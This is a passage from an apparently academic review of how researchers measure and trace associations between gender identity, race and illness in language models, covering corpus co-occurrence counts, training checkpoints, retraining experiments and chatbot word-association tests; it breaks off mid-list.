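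If the true infection rate were 10%, a sample of 61 could by chance include anywhere from about 2 to 11 infections, or 3% to 18%. If a study of this size found no significant difference from the general population, it would show only that there was no evidence of a difference. *Sexual Orientation and the Incidence of COVID-19* did not find more infections among gay men in Britain, but its sample was too small to settle the question.

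*Evidence of no difference* requires more than a non-significant result. Researchers first decide which differences would be too small to matter, for example a relative risk between 0.8 and 1.25. If the whole confidence interval lies within that range, they can conclude that the groups' risks are practically the same. An interval from 0.4 to 2.5 includes 1, but it is also compatible with less than half or more than twice the risk.

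Hafner and colleagues call the coronavirus link spurious. Biology supports them in that gender identity gives no one immunity, but infection rates could still differ because they also depend on work, housing and social contact. The safer conclusion is that no good evidence supports the link, which is enough to call it a stereotype if the model has learned it.

MERS is a better standard than COVID-19 for judging GPT-2 XL, because the model's training text predates COVID-19. About two-thirds of recorded MERS patients were men, so a lower probability for "coronavirus" after "a woman" than after "a man" would have been broadly accurate. This does not explain why the gender-diverse words also scored low.

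### Parasitic worms, poverty and place

Intestinal worms spread mainly where sanitation is poor and human waste contaminates the soil, so the risk depends on where people live and how poor they are. No known mechanism connects it with gender identity. Mixtral's negative association between worm infections and words like "genderqueer" might still be statistically accurate.

"Genderqueer" is an English word that people use mainly in rich countries, where these infections are uncommon, while "a man" can describe a man anywhere. Suppose that 20% of people in one region have worms and 0.1% in another, whatever their gender. The other figures are also invented:

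| | "A man" | "Genderqueer" |
|---|---|---|
| Share living in the high-risk region | 25% | 2% |
| Rate in the high-risk region | 20% | 20% |
| Rate in the low-risk region | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Overall rate | 5.1% | 0.5% |

The overall rate is ten times lower for people described as genderqueer, although gender makes no difference within either region. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, because it results from where people have lived. It could help a model predict text, but once a doctor knows where a patient has lived, the word "genderqueer" adds no information about worms. A program that lowered its estimate of the probability of worms because a patient from a high-risk region was genderqueer would be wrong.

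Prevalence figures alone would therefore be the wrong standard for this link. Researchers would have to compare people who live in similar places or name the place in the template, as in "The genderqueer person from rural Uganda has …".

### Whether an accurate link should stay

Some researchers hold that an accurate statistical link is knowledge and that a model should keep it. Wang and colleagues make the most developed case for this view. They reviewed 37 earlier bias benchmarks and found that models score higher on 32 of them by treating groups alike, even though groups sometimes differ in ways that matter. They also cite evidence that medical models that leave out race can be worse at correcting racial disparities.

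The proposed test has 1,000 questions on which the groups differ and 1,000 on which they do not, and it produces two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first set that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of questions in the second set on which the model wrongly singles out a group. If a model answers 700 of the first set correctly and wrongly singles out a group in 500 of the second, it scores 0.70 for difference awareness and 700 / (700 + 500) = 0.58 for contextual awareness. A model that treated the groups as different on every question would do well on difference awareness and badly on contextual awareness.

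Wang and colleagues tested ten chat models in 2024. Two models that scored at least 0.95 on older benchmarks rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness further. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it answered that neither sex was.

The benchmark does not cover medical differences, though its design would suit them. A low score would need careful interpretation, because a model that fails to link sickle cell disease with African ancestry may lack the fact. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the factual half of the benchmark for this reason.

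Xie and colleagues applied three methods for reducing bias to four biomedical models. Average performance on questions about medical research fell by 0.4 to 1.2 points, compared with at most 0.24 on general language tasks. They suggest that the methods deleted relevant medical information along with the stereotypes. But the losses are small and could also reflect general damage to the models' medical vocabulary.

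Other researchers reply that an accurate link can still do harm, for example when a model exaggerates it. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* points out that even illnesses more common in women affect many men, so a model that reflected real rates would remain uncertain about an individual patient's sex. If 65% of the patients with an illness are women and a model always describes the patient as a woman, it is right about which sex is more often affected but wrong about 35% of the patients.

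A second danger is applying the link to the wrong question. The high rate of depression among transgender people is a good reason for a doctor to ask about a patient's mood, but it does not justify diagnostic overshadowing. Keeling adds that clinical chatbots that repeat stereotyped associations could worsen the stigma patients already face. This can happen even if a statistic is correct.

Defenders of accurate links can answer that ignorance of them also harms patients. A doctor who did not know about the raised risk of mpox among gay and bisexual men might not test for it. Both sides can often agree to replace the group with a more specific risk factor. In 2023, for example, US regulators dropped special restrictions on blood donation by gay and bisexual men in favour of questions about recent sexual behaviour that apply to every donor.

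### Prostate cancer and the definition of gender

A third position disputes the categories themselves. The best-known case comes from Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, who devised the method for removing gender bias from word vectors that Hafner and colleagues criticise. They first found a gender direction g, the main direction in which pairs such as "she" and "he" differ. For each word that they considered gender-neutral, they removed the part of its vector w that lies along g:

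new w = w − (w · g) g

They then rescaled the result to its original length. After this step, "nurse" no longer leans towards "she".

The result depends on which words are treated as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues selected words whose dictionary definitions mention terms such as "man" or "female", then narrowed the list to those that seemed clearly gender-specific. The final list has 218 entries, including "prostate cancer" and "ovarian cancer", and these entries kept their gender associations. All ten crowd workers who rated the analogy "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer" found it appropriate, and none called it a stereotype.

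"Breast cancer" is not on the list, so the method removes its link with women, who make up at least 99% of patients according to Gray and Wu. The method therefore keeps links based on the definitions of words, not the prevalence of illnesses. Bolukbasi and colleagues admit that their choices are partly subjective and recommend adapting the list to each application.

They also considered the objection that gender associations might capture useful statistics. They chose to "err on the side of neutrality", because a program that relies on such associations could amplify them. So they reject some accurate links as too risky, but treat the links to the two cancers as a matter of definition.

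Hafner and colleagues object that this conflates gender with anatomy. Their criticism is supported by the fact that Bolukbasi and colleagues describe their list as words associated with a gender "by definition". A weaker claim, that "prostate" is associated with "he" but not exclusive to it, could be defended because most people called "he" do have a prostate. The issue also matters medically, because transgender women usually keep their prostate even after genital surgery and can develop prostate cancer.

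Deleting the link altogether would also have a drawback, because many medical notes mention "he" or "she" but no organs, and the pronoun is then useful evidence about anatomy. A model could keep the link as a probability, as long as an explicit statement about the patient's organs overrides it. A bias probe that names only a gender cannot show whether this happens, but adding a second sentence that mentions a prostate would test it.

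### Race-based medicine

Doctors have a similar dispute about race. Laboratories estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function, on average, than white participants with the same creatinine level.

Critics argued that race is a social category and a crude substitute for whatever causes the difference. They also pointed out that adjusting for race could delay Black patients' access to transplants. In the United States, patients can generally start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 received a result of 20.9 and had to wait longer to start.

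Defenders of the multiplier replied that it came from measurements and that dropping it would make the estimates for Black patients too low on average. Doctors might then prescribe doses that were too small, or withhold drugs that the patient's kidneys could handle. In 2021, a US task force recommended a new equation without race, along with wider use of cystatin C, a second blood marker that depends less on race. The new equation is somewhat less accurate for some patients if doctors measure only creatinine, so some disagreement about accuracy remains.

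A language model trained on older medical text may still apply the multiplier. This would be correct under the 2009 equation but an error under the 2021 recommendation. To judge such an answer, a researcher has to specify both the guideline and its date.

Sickle cell disease is a harder case for critics of race-based medicine because its rates differ so much between groups and the difference has a genetic cause. The gene is most common in people with ancestry from malarial regions, which include India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Greece and Italy as well as sub-Saharan Africa, so "Black" is a useful but imperfect proxy for that ancestry. A model that linked the disease only with Black patients would match most US statistics but could miss it in a patient whose family came from Greece.

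## Tracing an association to the training text

Medical evidence can show whether a link between a group and an illness is accurate, but not whether a model learned it. If the model's training text is public, researchers can look for the link there by counting how often an identity word and an illness word appear near each other. They then compare that count with the one expected from each word's overall frequency.

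Suppose a body of text has a million passages, of which 2,000 contain "transgender" and 5,000 contain "anxiety". If the words were unrelated, about ten passages would contain both. If 40 do, the words occur together four times as often as expected, and a model could have learned the link from the text. If only ten do, a strong association score has no obvious source in the text and is more likely to be an artefact. For rare words, finding no passage that contains both is only weak evidence of an artefact.

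Most developers do not disclose their training text, but a few large corpora are public. Google trained T5 on one of these, C4, so researchers could check the audit's T5 scores by counting co-occurrences in C4. Hafner and colleagues did not count co-occurrences in any corpus, but other researchers have for race, gender and illness.

### Disease counts in the Pile

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) searched the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, for words naming 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups (male, female and non-binary). It counted how often a disease and a group appeared within 50, 100 or 250 tokens of each other. The top-ranked results were the same for all three distances, so it used 250.

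They then tested two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, both trained only on the Pile. For each disease and group, a model scored ten sentences, such as "Diabetes patients are usually Black", and the average score set the group's rank for that disease. The researchers compared each model's rankings with the counts from the Pile and with US survey rates. They wanted survey rates for all 89 diseases but kept only 15 because the sources were so inconsistent.

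Their measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of groups and checks whether two rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Tau against the survey rates was close to zero for Pythia and Mamba models of every size, for both race and gender. The models mostly agreed better with the Pile, especially on gender. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack grounding in medical facts, and write in their introduction that the models' scores align with the training text. The results support the second claim only weakly. The racial group that a model ranked first often differed from the one with the most mentions in the Pile. The models ranked Hispanic people second to last for almost all 89 diseases, whereas Indigenous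 people were second to last in the Pile for 86 of them. Agreement with the text was also no better for diseases that the Pile mentions often, although a model has more chances to learn about those.

### Counts of mentions against rates of illness

The survey rates are the wrong standard here, which makes a tau near zero weaker evidence of ignorance. The study's main example of a template is about who the patients "usually" are, which depends on each group's share of patients, but the survey gives the rate within each group. The table shows how much this matters for arthritis, using figures from Chen and colleagues and population shares from *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024). The last column is a rough estimate made by multiplying rate by population share.

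| Group | Mentions near arthritis in the Pile | Cases per 10,000 people in the group | Share of US population | Estimated share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 37,163 | 2,200 | 57.8% | 66% |
| Black | 20,240 | 2,100 | 12.1% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 3,790 | 1,680 | 18.7% | 16% |
| Asian | 5,154 | 1,200 | 5.9% | 4% |
| Indigenous | 2,422 | 3,060 | 0.7% | 1% |

Indigenous people have the highest rate of arthritis but make up the smallest share of patients. If the Pile mentioned each group in proportion to its number of patients, white people would still come first and Indigenous people last. The Pile's ranking puts five pairs of groups in the same order as the rates and five in the opposite order, so tau is 0. It puts eight pairs in the same order as the estimated shares of patients and two in the opposite order, so tau is 0.6.

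The ten templates make three kinds of claim. Eight compare rates, with phrases such as "is more common in" and "have a higher risk of". One describes who the patients usually are. The last, which has the form "Black patients usually have arthritis", is false for almost any disease and group. An average over all ten therefore has no single correct answer, although the mismatch with the survey directly affects only a minority of the templates.

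Some of the survey figures are doubtful too. The rate given for perforated ulcers among white people is 570 per 10,000, or nearly 6%, a figure that must refer to ulcers in general. The rate of chronic kidney disease among Indigenous people is listed as 0, presumably because the figure was missing, yet the study ranks them last for that disease.

### The same group first for every disease

A larger problem is that a model scores the whole sentence, including the word for the group. If "Asian" is a likely word in these sentences, it raises the score for every disease, just as a common disease name raises the score for every group.

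This seems to have happened in the more widely used models that Chen and colleagues also tested. All four Llama 3 models ranked Asian people first for all 89 diseases in English and Black people first for all 89 in French. Beliefs about who falls ill could not explain this, since the diseases affect different groups and the facts do not depend on the language of the question. The models appear to give certain words a higher probability in certain sentences.

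The gender results support the same conclusion. By the survey rates, nine of the 15 diseases are more common in men and six in women. A model that always ranked men first would have an average tau of (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.20, and one that always ranked women first would have −0.20. Neither value measures medical knowledge, but both recur throughout the results. For instance, all five Mistral models scored 0.20 in French, where they always ranked men first, and −0.20 in Chinese, where they always ranked women first.

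A double difference would help show which diseases stand out for each group. It subtracts the group's average score over all 89 diseases from its score for each one. A model might rank Asian people first for every disease and still link hepatitis B with them more strongly than it links arthritis with them. The study's rankings don't show such differences, but its published scores would make them easy to calculate.

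Until someone does this, Cross-Care is weak evidence about whether these models learned disease links from their training text. It does show that raw co-occurrence counts poorly predict how a model ranks groups.

### Race words in web text

Hansen and colleagues examined mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama, a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens that imitates the training text of the first Llama models. They looked for race and gender words within 50 words on either side of each mention. Gender words appeared near 43.27% of the mentions, but race words near only 8.23%.

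Words for Black people made up 45.70% of the race words near diseases and words for white people 37.66%, although Black people are 12.05% of the US population and white people 57.84%. The researchers offer two explanations that are less troubling than an association between Black people and disease in web text. The word "black" is also a colour, and writers often leave race unstated when a person is white. Kohankhaki and colleagues suspected that the same habit was behind their results.

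A negative control could test these explanations. If "Black" also made up about 46% of the race words near the names of sports or musical instruments, the figure would not reflect a link with illness. Hansen and colleagues did not count any non-medical words. The choice of corpus and word lists also matters, since Chen and colleagues found that, in the Pile, white people were mentioned most often for 87 of the 89 diseases they studied.

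The researchers also compared RedPajama with patient descriptions that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. Asian patients with hepatitis B appeared slightly too often in RedPajama and far too often in GPT-4's descriptions. Hispanic patients with tuberculosis appeared too rarely in RedPajama but too often in the descriptions. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training text, so RedPajama is only a stand-in, and the comparison cannot show where the model's associations came from.

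Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong link from a small part of the text, or through an intermediate idea such as poverty. A single health report stating that tuberculosis is more common among Hispanic people could plausibly strengthen the link more than a hundred pages on which "tuberculosis" and "Hispanic" merely appear together. A co-occurrence count gives the report no more weight than any one of those pages.

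### Checking what the words mean

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, made such counts more informative. They tested whether models understood abbreviations that doctors use in their notes, many of which are ambiguous. "CA" can stand for cancer or California. For each abbreviation, they took up to 500 documents that contained both the abbreviation and its full form, and had GPT-4o judge whether the abbreviation had its medical meaning there. They scaled up the result to estimate the number of relevant documents in the whole corpus.

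Models explained the abbreviation correctly more often when there were more relevant documents, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.72 depending on the model. With raw counts, the correlations were only 0.44 to 0.66. The same method could remove "white blood cells" from a count of white patients. Chen and colleagues tried to do this with different software but gave up because it was too slow for the whole Pile.

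The study also shows that a link common in medical records may be almost absent from a general model's training text, so the corpus searched has to be the one the model learned from. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in a set of hospital notes, but Jia and colleagues estimate that only 12 documents in Dolma, a large public corpus, use it in that sense. Of the models they tested on this abbreviation, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could explain it. Across 100 abbreviations, frequency in the hospital notes correlated at only 0.15 with frequency in Dolma.

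These results concern vocabulary, not groups of people. Knowing what an abbreviation stands for is also simpler than knowing who has a disease, so we should expect counts to predict it better.

### A clinical model that contradicts its notes

If a model's associations contradict those in its training text, they might come from the model itself. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) draws this conclusion about ClinicalBERT, which was trained on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from those notes and measured the probability of words including "agitated", "refused" and "agreed", with White men as the reference group.

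Soetan compared the direction of each significant difference with the hospital notes. For instance, the model was less likely to predict "refused" for Black women than for white men, although the word appeared about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in white patients' notes. Of the 32 significant differences, 21 went in the opposite direction to the notes. Soetan concludes that the bias is mostly "model-generated" and that rebalancing the training text is unlikely to be enough to remove it.

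If a model's scores were unrelated to the notes, they would run against the notes about half the time. If the directions were as random as coin tosses, the probability of 21 or more of 32 running against the notes would be about 0.055, so the overall result is only slightly more lopsided than chance would often produce. For Black patients, 12 of 15 findings ran against the notes, and the probability of 12 or more is about 0.018. But this is the most striking result among three racial groups, and multiplying by three to correct for that gives 0.053. For Asian patients, most findings matched the notes.

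The number of findings is also uncertain. Soetan reports 32 in the results but 17 in the description of the method, and the two tables presented as complete list nine and eight, also 17 in total. One of these concerns white women and can't be tested against the notes, because Soetan gives word rates by race only. By those rates, 13 of the other 16 contradict the notes, a larger share than Soetan reports. However, several are double-counted, because the study compares Black men and Black women with a single rate for Black patients. After merging such pairs, nine of 11 contradict the notes. If each finding were equally likely to agree or disagree with the notes, the probability of at least nine disagreeing would be about 0.033.

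Even these 11 are not really independent. For Black patients, the model gave lower probabilities to "agitated", "refused", "requested", "agreed" and "declined". These words have little in common, so the inserted description may have disturbed the model's predictions in general. But ten of the 12 words for which Soetan gives rates were more frequent in Black patients' notes. Two general tendencies in opposite directions would produce many contradictions even if no individual word mattered.

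The rates also appear to come from a very small sample. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76 per 10,000 tokens, which is what a sample of about 2,100 tokens would produce. By the same reasoning, the sample for Hispanic patients had about 2,400 tokens. "Agitated" has a rate of 4.17 for Hispanic patients, which would be a single occurrence, and 4.38 for white patients. One more occurrence for Hispanic patients would turn that contradiction into an agreement. In all, seven of the 13 contradictions would disappear if the word had occurred once more or once less.

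Soetan also sorted the notes by the race in each patient's record. ClinicalBERT was trained only on the text of the notes, which may not mention race. If doctors wrote "refused" more often about Black patients but did not write that the patients were Black, the model had no direct way to learn the link. ClinicalBERT also started as an ordinary BERT model, so some of its associations may come from BERT's earlier training text.

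Soetan calls the contradictions "bias amplification", but the term usually means that a model strengthens a pattern in the same direction. If the notes used "refused" twice as often for one group and the model made the word four times as probable for that group, that would be amplification in the usual sense, but Soetan's method would classify it as a faithful reflection of the text.

The audit gives some reason to doubt that ClinicalBERT simply copies word rates from the notes it was trained on, but it does not show that the model generates the bias. A measurement artefact would explain the result at least as well, especially since Soetan acknowledges that the inserted descriptions may be rare in hospital notes.

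### Why words appear together

Even a reliable match between model and text would not explain why the text contains the pattern. One common reason is that some people are more likely than others to be written about (selection).

Suppose 1% of a population of a million are transgender, 1% have coronavirus, and the two are unrelated. Newspapers cover 10% of infected people because of the infection, 10% of transgender people because of their gender, and one in 1,000 of everyone else. The result is 1,009 articles about transgender people, of which 19 (1.9%) are about someone with coronavirus, and 1,970 articles about other people, of which 990 (50%) are. The infection rate is the same in both groups, but a model whose predictions matched the frequencies in these articles would give "coronavirus" an association score of about −3.3 after "transgender".

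Collider bias arises when two unrelated things both affect whether a case enters the data. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, looked for it in BERT and RoBERTa. The models filled in the missing pronoun in sentences such as "___ was a teenager, in 1953", with years from 1801 to 2011. Girls have always made up about half of all teenagers, but both models gave female pronouns a higher probability the later the year, with correlations above 0.75. McMilin attributes the trend to women gaining access to the kinds of careers that earn people a Wikipedia biography. The frequent use of "he" for people in general in older texts could also contribute.

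In another test, McMilin replaced the years with the names of Reddit forums, ordered by the share of women among their users. RoBERTa's training text included web pages that Reddit users had shared, while BERT's did not. The link between forum and pronoun was five to ten times weaker in BERT, as one would expect if the link came from those pages. McMilin treats the result as tentative because the two models differ in other ways and some forum topics are associated with men or women.

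Co-occurrence counts also ignore negation. The sentence "Being transgender is not a mental illness" adds one to the count of "transgender" near "mental illness", just as its opposite would. To study this problem, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether documents supported or rejected each of 12 disputed medical claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. In Dolma, an estimated 46,000 documents supported the link between vaccines and autism, but they made up 31% of the documents that took a side. About 330 documents supported magnet therapy for arthritis, but they made up 66% of those that took a side on that claim.

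The models' answers followed the percentages more closely than the counts. None of the three models with public training text rejected the claim about magnets or a similar one about fluoride and cancer, both of which had a high percentage of support. Twelve claims are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a model can learn what a text asserts as well as which words it contains. A bias probe may not detect this. A model might complete "The person who is transgender has" with "mental illness" because the words often appear together, even if it would deny the link when asked directly.

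Unrelated words can also appear on the same page. Jia and colleagues found this so often that they counted only documents in which the two terms were within 200 characters of each other. Many of the remaining documents were still neutral, and these were largely low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms. A clinic's website that lists "transgender care" and "travel vaccinations" in the same menu would add to a count in the same way. Cross-Care uses windows of 250 tokens, which are long enough to include many such unrelated pairs.

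### Comparing stages of training

Following a model through training gives stronger evidence. Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The first checkpoint is a useful control because the model has not yet been trained on any text, so any association score it produces must come from the probe.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured bias in more than 780 checkpoints using *CrowS-Pairs* and StereoSet, another set of stereotypical sentences with matching alternatives. One StereoSet pair is "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". For each pair, they also used pointwise mutual information to calculate how much more strongly the group was associated with the stereotypical word than with the alternative in a sample of the model's training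 text. They then tested whether pairs with a stronger association in the text also had a stronger bias in the model, controlling for word frequency and sentence length.

There was no such relation at the start of training, but from step 2,000 onwards it was consistently positive and significant in both models examined this way, Pythia and OLMo 2. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the bias appeared in about the first 7% of the initial training and changed little afterwards, even when the developers turned the model into a chatbot. The relation to the text grew as the model got better at predicting words in general, which suggests that it learned stereotypes the same way it learned everything else.

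This is better evidence than a single comparison with a finished model, because a flaw in the test sentences would have been there from the start of training. It doesn't rule out every artefact, because a frequency effect can also develop during training, and a statistical control may not remove all of it.

The study also shows that models trained on the same text can, by chance, differ considerably on a single type of bias. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models whose training differed only in the random seed, which determines details such as the model's starting values. The overall *CrowS-Pairs* score varied by only 3.94 percentage points between them, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. The audit's result for one illness in one model, such as worm infections in Mixtral, could vary at least as much if Mistral AI trained the model again.

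Researchers compared models trained on versions of a corpus that each left out one source. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two. They trained only one model on each version, so some of these changes may be due to the random seed, which makes comparisons between training texts hard to interpret.

### Changing the text and retraining

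The most direct way to test whether a text causes an association is to change the text and retrain the model. Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, but Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (*Rewriting History*, 2025) repeat only a short stretch of training. They start from a checkpoint of OLMo 2, edit the documents that come next in the training data, and train the model on the edited version. They then compare the result with a model trained on the original documents in the same order.

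One experiment on gender and occupations used 783 pairs of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and asked the model which person the pronoun referred to. The model was often right when the pronoun matched the stereotype of the occupation and wrong when it did not. The researchers found the occupations for which this happened and swapped the pronouns in every document that mentioned them, changing "he" to "she" or the reverse. After retraining, the gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences was smaller in models with one billion and seven billion parameters, for both male and female occupations.

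Here the training text clearly caused at least part of the bias. The test sentences stayed the same, so an artefact of their wording could not explain the change. The researchers repeated each training run three times, because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

In an experiment on facts, co-occurrence only partly explained what a model learned. The researchers chose facts that the model had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and replaced the documents that mentioned both names in the preceding stretch of training text. The model's accuracy on these facts fell, but it remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned *either* name, the model no longer learned the facts. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so general damage to the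 model does not explain these results.

Documents that mention only one of the two names therefore also seem to matter, although the larger edit replaced far more text, up to 43.7% of the documents compared with at most 4.7% for the smaller edit. The model may also have learned part of each fact from earlier text. Either way, a low count of "transgender" near an illness does not prove that a model could not have learned a link between them.

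Nobody appears to have used this method on links between gender identity and illness. Mixtral's training text is secret, so the test would need an open model, such as OLMo 2, provided it showed the audit's general association with mental illness. A researcher could replace "genderqueer" with an unrelated adjective of similar frequency, such as "ambidextrous", in documents that also mention a mental illness. Making the opposite change in an equal number of documents on other subjects would keep both words as common as before. If the score for mental illness then fell after "genderqueer" and rose after "ambidextrous", the model would have learned the link from those documents. If neither score changed, the word's rarity or grammar would become a more likely explanation, though the model might also have learned the link earlier or from documents about other gender-diverse people.

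## Testing chatbots through word choices and patient cases

The developers of most leading chatbots do not let researchers search the training text, retrain the model or read its token probabilities. Researchers who can only send prompts usually ask the chatbot to pair words with groups, or give it patient cases.

### The word association test

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) devised the best-known test of this kind in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys, and slower answers count as a sign of a weaker association. The chatbot version ignores speed and looks only at choices. A prompt lists some words and asks the chatbot to write one of two group words after each. In a test of gender and careers, the group words might be "Julia" and "Ben", and the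 list might mix seven words about weddings with seven about offices. The score is

bias = N(Julia, wedding) / [N(Julia, wedding) + N(Julia, office)] + N(Ben, office) / [N(Ben, wedding) + N(Ben, office)] − 1

where N(Julia, wedding) is the number of wedding words that the chatbot pairs with Julia. A fully stereotypical answer scores 1, a fully reversed one −1, and an even split 0.

Suppose Julia receives three wedding words and one office word, and Ben receives the other four wedding words and six office words. The formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. Bai and colleagues use the same counts as an example but divide by the seven words of each kind, which gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. Dividing by seven is the better method, because the printed formula breaks down if one name receives no words at all. It also makes the score easier to understand. Ben's share of the office words is 1 minus Julia's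 share, so

3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 3/7 − 1/7

The score is Julia's share of the wedding words minus her share of the office words. A chatbot that chose "Julia" for every word would score 0, so a general preference for one name cancels out, much as it does in a double difference.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias on 19 of them. GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on older tests. For example, it had correctly answered "not enough information" to 98% of ambiguous questions about social groups. But when asked to label eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words as "white" or "black", it chose "white" for every pleasant word and "black" for every unpleasant one.

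### How a forced choice can create a link

The prompt requires the chatbot to assign every word to a group, even if it has almost no preference. Suppose a chatbot assigns a probability of 51% to "black" and 49% to "white" as the label for "awful". If it always gives its most probable answer, it will write "black" every time, as would a chatbot that assigns "black" a probability of 99%.

The list also contains two kinds of words and two labels, so a chatbot that has paired "horrible" with one label may give that label to every word of the same kind and the other label to the rest. All sixteen answers then follow from a single choice. If a chatbot always sorts the words this way and picks the stereotypical direction 60% of the time, each list scores 1 or −1 and the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An average close to 1 shows that the chatbot reliably picks the stereotypical direction, but not that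 the association is strong.

People sort in this way too. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch urban youth variety in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. They asked 40 Dutch speakers to pair Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names that did or did not suggest a migration background. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, the participants gave every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard word to the other. They had probably noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately. The chatbots' answers varied more from word to word, so sorting is a less complete explanation of their scores. (The link is also partly accurate, since Straattaal developed among young people in migrant communities.)

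A "neither" option would show how often the chatbot chooses a group when it doesn't have to. If it answers "neither" for 90 of 100 negative words, "transgender" for nine and "cisgender" for one, it rarely chooses a group, but its choices are heavily skewed. Bai and colleagues' prompt has no such option. Marcuzzi and colleagues offered one in their comparison of question types, and the models chose a group less often but still strongly favoured one side when they did. Their choices were also heavily skewed when the prompt told them to answer at random. Leaving the neutral answers out of the score would exaggerate how often this preference matters.

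The order of the options is easier to control. *SPAGBias* (2026) asked models whether places such as kitchens and garages suit men or women. Reversing the two options changed the results more than any other rewording, and often produced the opposite answer for neutral places such as a bus stop. Bai and colleagues shuffled both the group words and the listed words and varied the instructions, so order is unlikely to explain their averages.

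Neutral words such as "gravel" and "Wednesday" would serve as a negative control. If a chatbot assigns half of the neutral words to "transgender" but 80% of the negative words, the negative words are responsible for the link. A researcher could also replace the group words with "Tuesday" and "Thursday" to see what scores sorting alone produces. Matching the group names by frequency would address some models' tendency to place rare names closer to unpleasant words. Bai and colleagues took their names and words from psychology experiments, and their article describes neither neutral words nor frequency matching.

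Another remedy is to give every question a correct answer. Cohen and Kincaid (2026) did this in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*. A model saw a word such as "salary" and had to choose between "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", or between the same categories with the genders swapped. The career option is correct both times, so a model that makes more mistakes after the swap must be reacting to the genders. The researchers first estimated how often a model gave a valid answer, so that refusals would not count as mistakes, and then compared accuracy among the valid answers:

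ΔP = P(correct | stereotypical pairing) − P(correct | swapped pairing)

For careers, ΔP was 0.086 in Claude Sonnet 4, or about seven extra mistakes in 80 questions, compared with 0.017 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 in GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is compatible with zero. This test avoids the problem of forced choice, but a capable model could have a strong association and still answer correctly.

Other answer formats give mixed results. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found much less bias in two small models when they rated their agreement on a scale than when they picked an answer, but the averages were low partly because extreme ratings in opposite directions cancelled out. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found stereotyped answers even in sentence-completion tasks that did not offer two groups to choose from. Forced choice can therefore exaggerate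 or create a link, but it does not account for all the bias researchers have found.

### "Transgender" and "cisgender" in seven models

Hirsch and colleagues, whose appointment task is described earlier, also ran the word test with "transgender" and "cisgender" as the group words. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, a smaller version of each, and Llama 3 70B, in English and Spanish. They took the words from a list of prejudices they had compiled in consultation with transgender people. The words fell into eight categories: emotions, morality, risk, veracity, appearance, knowledge, legality and crime, and life outcomes. Each category had 15 positive and 15 negative words, and each of its 50 prompts used five positive and five negative words.

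Most scores were positive, meaning the models tended to give the negative words to "transgender" and the positive ones to "cisgender". The pattern was most consistent for appearance, risk and veracity. When the researchers asked whether it was appropriate to assign characteristics this way, the models answered that it was not.

None of the eight categories is about health, although the risk list includes "suicide", "self-harm" and "injury". A link between transgender people and those words could come from reports about their distress as well as from hostility towards them. The study varied the instructions but offered no "neither" option and included no neutral words.

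The choice of comparison word may also affect the result. Rarity is not an obvious explanation, because "cisgender" is the rarer word and should have been paired with more negative words if rarity were the cause. But "transgender" appears in hostile articles and crime reports whose writers have little reason to use "cisgender". Repeating the test with "left-handed" in place of "cisgender" would show how much the result depends on the comparison word.

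Health enters through the appointment task, in which the models chose between a transgender and a cisgender patient. The researchers presented 100 pairs of invented patients, each pair twice with the order reversed. When the models saw no symptoms, the results for the eight kinds of appointment were:

- For HIV care, tests for other sexually transmitted infections and mental health care, both OpenAI models and both Gemini models favoured the transgender patient.
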